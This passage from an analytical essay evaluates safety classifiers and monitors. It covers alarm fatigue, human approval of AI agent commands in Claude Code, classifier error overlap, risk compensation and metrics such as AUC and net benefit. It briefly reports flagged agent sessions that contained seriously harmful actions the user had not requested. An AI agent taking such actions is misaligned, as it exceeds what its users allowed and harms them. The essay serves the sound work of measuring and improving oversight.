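People may also stop responding to a tool that flags too often. If the tool misses a share m of dangers and people act on a share ρ of its correct flags, they stop a share (1 − m)ρ of all dangers. Lowering the threshold reduces m, but the extra false alarms can reduce ρ so much that people stop fewer dangers overall.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students did a demanding task while responding to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

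This pattern would reverse the case for a cautious monitor in the earlier example. Monitor A flags 98 of 100 dangers, but only 9% of its flags are correct. Monitor B flags 70 of the dangers, and 41% of its flags are correct. If people respond to the same percentage of flags as are correct, and can't tell true flags from false ones, they act on about 9 dangers and 89 false alarms with A, and about 29 dangers and 41 false alarms with B. B is therefore safer however missed dangers are weighed against false alarms.

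A flags 1.4 times as many dangers as B, so it stops fewer dangers than B once people are more than 1.4 times as likely to act on B's flags. This doesn't apply to a filter that blocks automatically, because nobody has to respond to its flags.

#### Evidence from hospitals and tornado warnings

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about drug interactions and allergies. For reminders about recommended care, the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. If the extra reminders caused this fall, clinicians would accept the most reminders in total when they received three per visit, and fewer if they received a fourth. The median was 3.2 reminders per visit.

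But the study compared clinicians without changing how many reminders they received, so something else may explain the pattern. Rejecting an unhelpful alert can also be the right decision. The clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over time, which suggests that the number of alerts and repeats was a bigger problem than clinicians getting used to them.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This figure is self-reported and does not measure how often nurses responded to alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4.

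Tornado warnings provide some evidence that false alarms can increase deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004 and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The paper concludes that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

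Other evidence suggests that false alarms don't always make people less responsive to true ones. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, questions whether false tornado alarms make the public complacent. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts about aircraft that might come too close together, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and they often acted before the alert. Controllers can watch the traffic themselves, so they may depend less on the alarm than a nurse who is in a different room from the patient.

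#### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once per session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who click quickly may reach 50 prompts more often. People may also be more careful with their own files than in a test environment.

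In normal use, people approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

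*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Referring 64% of actions to this reviewer, instead of all of them, cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 57% to 42%. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and a 17% refusal rate early in a session suggests that real reviewers can start far below perfect reliability.

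### Overlapping errors

A second filter adds protection only if it catches dangers that the first one misses. If the first misses 10% of dangers, adding a second that misses 20%, independently of the first, lets only 2% through both. A more accurate second filter that misses only 10% adds no protection if it misses exactly the same dangers as the first, so 10% still get through.

Between these extremes, the share of dangers that both filters miss is

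m₁m₂ + φ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)],

where m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates and φ is the correlation between their misses on dangerous cases. If both miss 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × φ. A correlation above 0.11 therefore makes the second filter less useful than an independent one that misses twice as many dangers.

Two filters that share training data or an underlying model are likely to share blind spots, and an attacker can search for wording that gets past both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends layers of protection with different strengths and weaknesses. But filters can look different and still miss the same cases, so a team has to measure how much their misses overlap.

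Anthropic's experiment makes this possible for a person and a classifier. The company ran the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions without asking the user, on the same dangerous commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

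The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier passed if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. They refused only 6, so using both checks would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Even with independent errors, the miss rate would have been 9.5%, so most of this weakness comes from how rarely the testers refused anything.

The correlation in this table is only about 0.09, which suggests that accuracy can still matter more than overlap. If both of the possible second filters in the example had this correlation with the first, adding the one that misses 10% would leave 1.8% of dangers undetected, and adding the one that misses 20% would leave 3.0%. The more accurate filter is the worse choice only if its misses overlap considerably more with the first filter's. Two similar language models might overlap that much, but this experiment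 can't show whether they do.

Safety also depends on how the layers are connected. In the examples so far, either check can block something dangerous. But a second check that only reviews the first one's flags, like the one suggested for ExpGuard, cannot catch what the first one missed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a classifier. Its second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

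If one action in a thousand were dangerous, adding this second stage would raise accuracy from about 91.5% to 99.6%. It would still increase the total harm if a miss were more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio that high is possible, because a false alarm here usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, while a miss could delete a company's data.

### Risk compensation

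Risk compensation means taking more risk because protection has improved. If a classifier halves its miss rate, the number of misses rises only if the system receives more than twice as many dangerous cases. If the number of cases stays the same, each miss would have to do more than twice as much harm for total harm to rise.

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive after seatbelt laws, partly offsetting the belts' benefit. A partial offset still leaves people safer than before. *Alignment Backfire* also cites a 2004 paper that linked helmet rules in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises the same concern about AI safety features but offers no measurements.

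#### A safeguard that a company relaxed

Anthropic relaxed one safeguard in Claude Code because another had improved. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so users no longer approve each action unless they choose to. The testers' decisions added so little in the experiment that removing this check should make a typical user only slightly less safe.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that switching from manual approval to auto mode did not make the system less safe. However, users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer, and teams that adopted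 it submitted about 25% more code changes, so a comparison of total harm would have to count this extra activity.

A careful user who caught 95% of dangerous commands would be less safe with this classifier, which caught 89% in the experiment. In an earlier article, Anthropic called switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

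#### More dangerous systems

A developer might also release a more capable and more dangerous system because its classifier had improved. The evidence for this kind of risk compensation is thin, and the main arguments are theoretical. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a specific use. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the second company can reduce safety, while suitable rules for both can improve it. The model concerns regulation, so it supports the claim about classifiers only indirectly.

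Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, so giving it to her would make the fall worse. Their argument has three main premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen.
2. The more powerful the system is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until the system is more powerful.

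On these premises, a classifier that prevents small accidents could make the first serious one more destructive. Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies, including that safety might improve faster than danger grows, that other measures could limit the damage, and that people could learn from failures. They argue that all face serious difficulties.

For classifiers, the argument depends mainly on the third premise, that developers keep building more powerful systems while the classifier prevents accidents that would otherwise have slowed them down. The argument doesn't apply to a hospital that improves its triage classifier without making anything else more dangerous.

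## Metrics that show whether the system became safer

Monitor A, from the earlier example, misses 2 of 100 dangerous cases and raises 990 false alarms on 9,900 safe ones. Monitor B misses 30 and raises 99. Which one looks better depends on the metric:

| Metric | A | B | False alarms that count as much as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 98.7% | 1 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 11 at A's score, 2.8 at B's |
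| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.845 | 99 |
| Net benefit at a 1% threshold | 0.0088 | 0.0069 | 99 |

Replacing A with B removes about 32 false alarms for each miss it adds. B scores higher on metrics that weight a miss less than 32 times as heavily as a false alarm, and A scores higher on metrics that weight it more. Anyone who picks one of these metrics is also deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, often without realising it.

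### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight at every base rate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of dangerous cases flagged and the share of safe cases passed, so it equals 1 − (m + f)/2, where m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. A rise of one percentage point in either rate lowers it by half a point. With 100 dangerous cases and 9,900 safe ones, one percentage point is 1 miss or 99 false alarms, so balanced accuracy gives a miss 99 times the weight of a false alarm.

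In general, this ratio is (1 − π)/π, the number of safe cases per dangerous one. It is 1 if half the cases are dangerous and 999 if one in a thousand is. But a danger isn't more harmful just because it is rare. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, A does about two and a half times as much harm as B but still has the higher balanced accuracy. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, considers both equal weights for the two errors and weights inversely proportional to class size "almost certainly inappropriate", because people choose them for convenience rather than by judging how serious each error is.

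With F1, the ratio of false alarms to misses that count equally depends on the classifier's score. At a score of F, removing one miss raises F1 as much as removing 2/F − 1 false alarms. Most guard models score between 0.8 and 0.95 on benchmarks, where a miss counts as only 1.1 to 1.5 false alarms, so the guard model with the higher F1 can easily miss more dangerous cases. F1 also changes with the base rate. If half the cases were dangerous, A would score 0.94 and B 0.82, which reverses their order.

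### Miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

A and B have different false-alarm rates, so their miss rates alone don't show which classifier is better at recognising danger. A fairer test sets their thresholds so that the false-alarm rates match, then compares the misses. A common version, which Ferreira and colleagues list, is recall when 95% of valid inputs pass. This metric doesn't depend on the base rate, and it can show a loss of recall that AUC doesn't show, as it did when Chegini and colleagues tested reasoning models.

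The false-alarm limit has to suit the system. If 1% of cases are dangerous and a team can check 200 flags per 10,000 cases, the team needs to know the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, not 5%. The miss rate at a given limit can't show whether the limit itself is sensible. If misses are harmful enough, it may be safer to hire more reviewers and lower the threshold.

### The area under the ROC curve

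AUC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, a cost ratio or a base rate, so it seems neutral. But, as earlier examples showed, it doesn't change when the threshold does, and it can be misleading when ROC curves cross. Hand argues that it has a deeper fault because it evaluates different classifiers with different cost ratios.

His argument starts with an analyst who doesn't know the cost ratio. The analyst gives each possible ratio a weight, finds the classifier's lowest possible loss at each one, and takes the weighted average of these losses. With one particular set of weights, which comes from the classifier's own scores, this average depends only on AUC and the base rate. For a calibrated classifier, the best threshold at a cost ratio r is 1/(1 + r), and r gets a large weight if many cases score near that threshold.

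Suppose 10% of cases are dangerous and two classifiers are calibrated. The first gives half the cases a score of 1% and the rest 19%. Its AUC corresponds to an average over two equally likely assumptions, that a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm and that it is 4.3 times as harmful. The second gives half the cases 5% and the rest 15%, so the ratios for its AUC are 19 and 5.7. But the harm of a missed danger doesn't depend on which classifier missed it. Hand likens comparing classifiers by AUC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the people's heights.

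Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The default weights follow a Beta(2,2) distribution over r/(1 + r), which is symmetrical around equal costs and puts only 2.8% of the weight on ratios above 9 and 0.03% on ratios above 99. The default is therefore unsuitable for most safety classifiers. Hand recommends that researchers who have their own view of the costs choose weights that reflect it, and report the default as well.

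#### Replies to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the inconsistency comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, partly because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, and that every value of r/(1 + r) is equally likely, whatever the threshold. The expected loss is then

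2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2.

The weights no longer depend on the classifier, so AUC is a consistent measure under these assumptions. But at a base rate of 1%, the expected loss is 0.49 for a classifier that ranks every case correctly and 0.51 for one that ranks every case backwards. Nearly all of the loss comes from choosing the threshold at random, so this average is of little use to a team that chooses its threshold by weighing the consequences of each type of error.

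Flach and colleagues also criticise the H measure. They show that it is a variation on the area under the cost curve, an older plot, and argue that its default weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights.

*When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2013) extends Hand's objection and allows an exception. The objection holds even without costs, because averaging the share of correct classifications in the same way still uses a different distribution of thresholds for each classifier. The exception is screening, where a team will flag a fixed share of cases but doesn't yet know what share. AUC is then consistent, but it treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A team that can review at most 2% of its cases would be judging classifiers mostly on shares it will never use.

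To address this dispute in practice, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) suggest starting from how the user will set the threshold. The user applies the threshold-setting method that fits the available information about costs and base rates, then compares the models' expected losses. For a monitor with a known threshold, this means measuring its errors at that threshold. AUC is still useful earlier, when developers want to know whether a model can rank cases at all.

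Some researchers replace AUC with the area under the precision–recall curve. Ferreira and colleagues consider it better when one class is much rarer than the other. Flores and colleagues cite criticism that it lacks a clear theoretical justification, and point out that, like AUC, it doesn't account for the size of the scores.

### Calibration error

Calibration error measures how far predicted risks are from actual ones. The usual version groups cases by score, finds the gap between the average score and the actual share of dangerous cases in each group, and averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. It doesn't account for how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm, so a gap counts the same whether or not it changes a decision.

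Suppose 10,000 cases include 1,000 with a true risk of 2% and 100 with a true risk of 80%, and the rest are safe. Model C gives the 1,000 cases a score of 0.5% and scores the rest correctly, so its calibration error is 0.15 percentage points. Model D gives the 100 high-risk cases a score of 60% and scores the rest correctly, so its calibration error is 0.20 points. At r = 99 the threshold is 1%. Model C therefore passes the whole 2% group and misses the 20 dangerous cases in it, out of 100 dangerous cases overall, while Model D misses none despite its larger calibration error.

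A calibration plot is more useful than the average calibration error because it shows where predicted and observed rates differ. The team can then check the part of the plot around its threshold.

### Cost curves

A cost curve shows how the choice between classifiers changes with the cost ratio and the base rate. Flach and colleagues explain the method, which Drummond and Holte developed. The horizontal axis combines the two quantities into one:

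z = rπ/(rπ + 1 − π).

The vertical axis shows expected harm as a share of the harm from getting every case wrong. This share equals zm + (1 − z)f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Each operating point becomes a straight line from its false-alarm rate at z = 0 to its miss rate at z = 1. A's line falls from 10% to 2%, B's rises from 1% to 30%, and they cross at z = 0.24.

Adding lines for a monitor that never flags and one that always flags gives four ranges of r. At a base rate of 1%, never flagging does the least harm when r is below 1.4, B does from 1.4 to 32, A does from 32 to about 4,460, and flagging everything does above that. At a base rate of 0.1%, A does less harm than B only when r is above about 320.

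The usual cost curve follows the lowest line at each value of z, which assumes that someone always sets the best threshold. Flach and colleagues call this optimistic. A team comparing systems should draw the lines for the thresholds it will use.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge whether a medical prediction model leads to better decisions. It calculates a net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines with a formula equivalent to

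net benefit = π(1 − m) − (1 − π)f × t/(1 − t).

Here t is the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would want to act. If t is the right threshold for the cost ratio, t/(1 − t) equals 1/r, so each false alarm cancels 1/r of a correct flag. The formula then simplifies to π − H/r, where H is the expected harm per case. At a given base rate and cost ratio, the classifier with the higher net benefit therefore has the lower expected harm.

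At a 1% threshold, A catches 98 dangerous cases per 10,000, and subtracting 10 for its 990 false alarms gives a net benefit of 88. B catches 70, and subtracting 1 for its 99 false alarms gives 69. A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds and includes the options of flagging everything and flagging nothing. The table shows net benefit per 10,000 cases, which is always 0 for flagging nothing.

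| Threshold | Cost ratio | A | B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 97 | 70 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 88 | 69 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 78 | 68 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | 46 | 65 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | −12 | 59 | −1,000 |

B overtakes A at a threshold of about 3%, and at 10% A is worse than having no monitor. The base rate in this example is 1%, so at a 1% threshold both this metric and balanced accuracy weight one miss the same as 99 false alarms. They must therefore rank the monitors in the same order, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for the result at 1%.

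A and B keep the same error rates throughout the table, as if each gave only a yes or a no. When a model gives probabilities, the threshold determines what it flags, and poor calibration lowers its net benefit. *Decision curve analysis*, an article on confidence intervals for net benefit, gives the example of two models that predict prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model had an AUC of 0.67 and the PCPT model 0.61, but Sunnybrook was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't add AUC and calibration error to decide which model to use, because they have different units, but net benefit includes the effects of both.

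Net benefit still requires a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. When two decision curves cross, as A's and B's do, the plot shows which classifier is better at each ratio, but not which ratio is right. Net benefit also treats all misses as equally harmful.

### When the base rate is uncertain

A net benefit figure depends on one base rate, which may be wrong or change. Flores and colleagues therefore fix the cost ratio and average net benefit over a range of base rates. They ask experts for the range's lower and upper limits and weight it evenly in log odds, so a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 has about half its weight below one in 1,000. At each base rate, the method adjusts the model's probabilities to that rate before applying the threshold.

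One version of net benefit rewards correct passes, while Vickers and Elkin's version penalises false alarms. At any given base rate and cost ratio, the two differ by the same amount for every classifier, so they rank classifiers in the same order.

A simpler calculation keeps the error rates of A and B fixed and assumes the base rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, with even weight in log odds. A then has the higher average net benefit when r is above about 14. This threshold is lower than the 32 required at a base rate of exactly 1% because the higher base rates contribute more dangers to the average. At r = 99, A is better on average, but B is better whenever the base rate is below about 0.3%, which covers a quarter of the range in log odds. A team should therefore look at the results at both ends of the range as well as the average.

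The cost ratio is often uncertain too. Flores and colleagues can average over both quantities, but the formulas then become hard to interpret and slow to compute. Repeating the calculation for a few cost ratios is easier to explain.

The researchers applied their method to predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in a public American data set. AUC was noticeably better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, and the model did separate African American patients who died from those who survived more sharply. But its probabilities for African American patients were badly miscalibrated, while miscalibration barely affected the model's performance for Caucasian patients. The method measures the effects of separation and miscalibration in the same units, so the researchers could compare them directly. They warn that the sample is too small to support general conclusions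 about the two groups.

### From errors to accidents

All the metrics so far count the classifier's errors, but a system can have fewer errors and more accidents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three metrics based on what happens after an error. The metrics apply to a monitor that intervenes when a machine-learning model seems to be wrong. Each situation gets a safety score, which is low if an accident follows, and a mission score, which is low if the system stops doing its job.

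- Safety Gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it.
- Residual Hazard is the average safety score with a perfect model minus the average with the monitored one.
- Availability Cost is the average mission score without the monitor minus the average with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. If the scores depend only on whether the monitor detects the model's errors, the three metrics are rescaled versions of recall, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. They add information when the scores are based on what the whole system does.

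Guerin and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, usually while the researchers disturbed the camera image with faults such as smoke or glare. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if objects appeared too suddenly. In a separate test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor checked the candidates in higher resolution. The researchers scored both monitors in two ways:

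| | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, judged as an error detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, judged by accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, judged by unsafe sites rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone, judged by the site it chose | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

Measured as an error detector, the car's monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors and reduced availability only slightly. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Braking ended the run, so a single false alarm near the start eliminated almost all of that run's driving time. A real car could set off again and would lose less time. The safety result is also uncertain because there were so few accidents.

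The safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian. A rear-end crash caused by a false stop would have counted as lost availability, not lost safety. A team therefore has to decide which accidents to include before it can trust the Safety Gain.

The drone's monitor rejected most of the unsafe sites but removed only about a third of the hazard from the final choice of site. If it rejected a good site, there might be no other safe one, and the drone would open its parachute wherever it was. False alarms could therefore make the landing more dangerous, and the Safety Gain was negative for some choices. The researchers left out Availability Cost because mission progress didn't matter in an emergency.

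#### Landing an aircraft by camera

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied the three metrics to a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The test used 2,212 synthetic images and three monitors. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was within its specified approach path, another looked for unusual images, and the third looked for unusual activity inside the model.

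| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Approach path | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Unusual images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Unusual model activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the model's errors but rejected 39% of its correct results. Accuracy, measured as the share of results that were rightly accepted or rejected, fell from 79.8% without monitors to 58.4% with all three. The monitors still reduce expected harm if accepting a wrong result is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one. But Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

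A Residual Hazard of zero can also be misleading. When the researchers blurred the images moderately, the monitor for unusual images missed no errors. Its Safety Gain of 0.421 and Availability Cost of 0.579 add up to 1, which means it rejected every image.

This study scored each image separately, so its results are closer to the error-detector scores in Guerin and colleagues' tests than to the accident scores. Losing one image may not matter if another arrives a moment later, but losing many in a row during a landing could be serious, and the average doesn't show whether the losses were isolated or consecutive. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had not, so a simulated landing would be a useful next step.

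#### A monitor that prevented nothing

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, compared five monitors for a system that detects objects in road images. They first counted every missed object, then only the failures to detect a stopped car ahead, which could cause a crash. Their own monitor caught none of these hazardous failures, so its Safety Gain on them was zero, though its Availability Cost of 0.032 was the lowest of the five. They still conclude that their monitor improves safety while keeping the system available.

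A neural-network monitor had the highest Safety Gain, 0.0048, but its Availability Cost was 0.769. It needlessly rejected about 160 images for each hazardous failure it caught, so it reduces total harm only if such a failure is more than about 160 times as bad as a needless rejection.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same test, because together they make up the hazard of the same unmonitored system. In Salvi and colleagues' results, the total ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057, or 9 to 13 hazardous failures in roughly 2,300 images. The difference is unexplained, and with so few failures even correct figures would be very uncertain.

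### How many dangerous cases a test needs

A test with no misses doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent dangerous cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of giving this result is about

m = 3/n.

If a classifier misses none of 100 dangerous cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 dangerous cases with no misses, or about 475 with one miss. If 1% of all cases are dangerous, finding 300 of them means labelling about 30,000 random cases, and the system could still miss up to 100 dangerous cases in every million cases it handles.

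To allow for sampling error in their safety argument, Salvi and colleagues use a common margin-of-error formula that fails when a test finds no errors. The margin is proportional to the square root of γ(1 − γ)/n, where γ is the observed error rate and n is the number of test cases. If a test of 20 cases finds no errors, γ is zero and so is the margin, although the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

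Safe cases are usually plentiful, so false-alarm rates are much easier to measure than miss rates. If A's results came from a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9.4% to 10.6% for its false-alarm rate and 0.2% to 7% for its miss rate.

Detecting a change in the miss rate is harder than setting a limit on it. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 2%, a team with separate test sets would need about 2,300 dangerous cases for each classifier. The team needs fewer cases if it runs both classifiers on the same ones and looks at the dangerous cases where they disagree. If both are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour the old classifier as the new one. Six disagreements would then all favour the same classifier only about 3% of the time, but five would do so about 6% of the time. A team that finds two or three new misses has a reason to investigate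 them but can't yet say that the miss rate has changed.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but the 16 variants of each case in the ChatGPT Health test are not. They also don't cover dangers the test leaves out.

### What to report when a classifier changes

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends four things as essential: AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. This is a good minimum for evaluating a medical model. A team that replaces one safety classifier with another also needs to know what the change does to the system, so its comparison should include:

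- **Error counts.** Give the misses and false alarms for both classifiers on the same cases, at the thresholds the system will use, along with the number of dangerous and safe cases.
- **New misses.** List the dangers that the old classifier caught and the new one misses, and the reverse. Group them by type and severity, because a smaller total can include more of the worst cases.
- **The effect of the threshold.** Compare the miss rates at the same false-alarm rate. If the new classifier is better there but misses more in use, its threshold is probably too high.
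- **The expected base rate.** Give a range for real use and explain where it comes from. Recalculate the results for both ends of the range.
- **The break-even cost ratio.** State how many false alarms the change removes for each miss it adds, or the reverse. Then give the net benefit over a plausible range of cost ratios, with no classifier and flagging everything as alternatives.
- **Uncertainty.** Give an upper limit for each miss rate and the number of independent dangerous cases behind it, especially if the test found no misses.
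- **Results for the whole system.** Compare accidents or injuries with the old and new classifiers, including any that false alarms cause. Let the agent retrain or the staff get used to the new classifier first, and record any other safeguards that changed at the same time.
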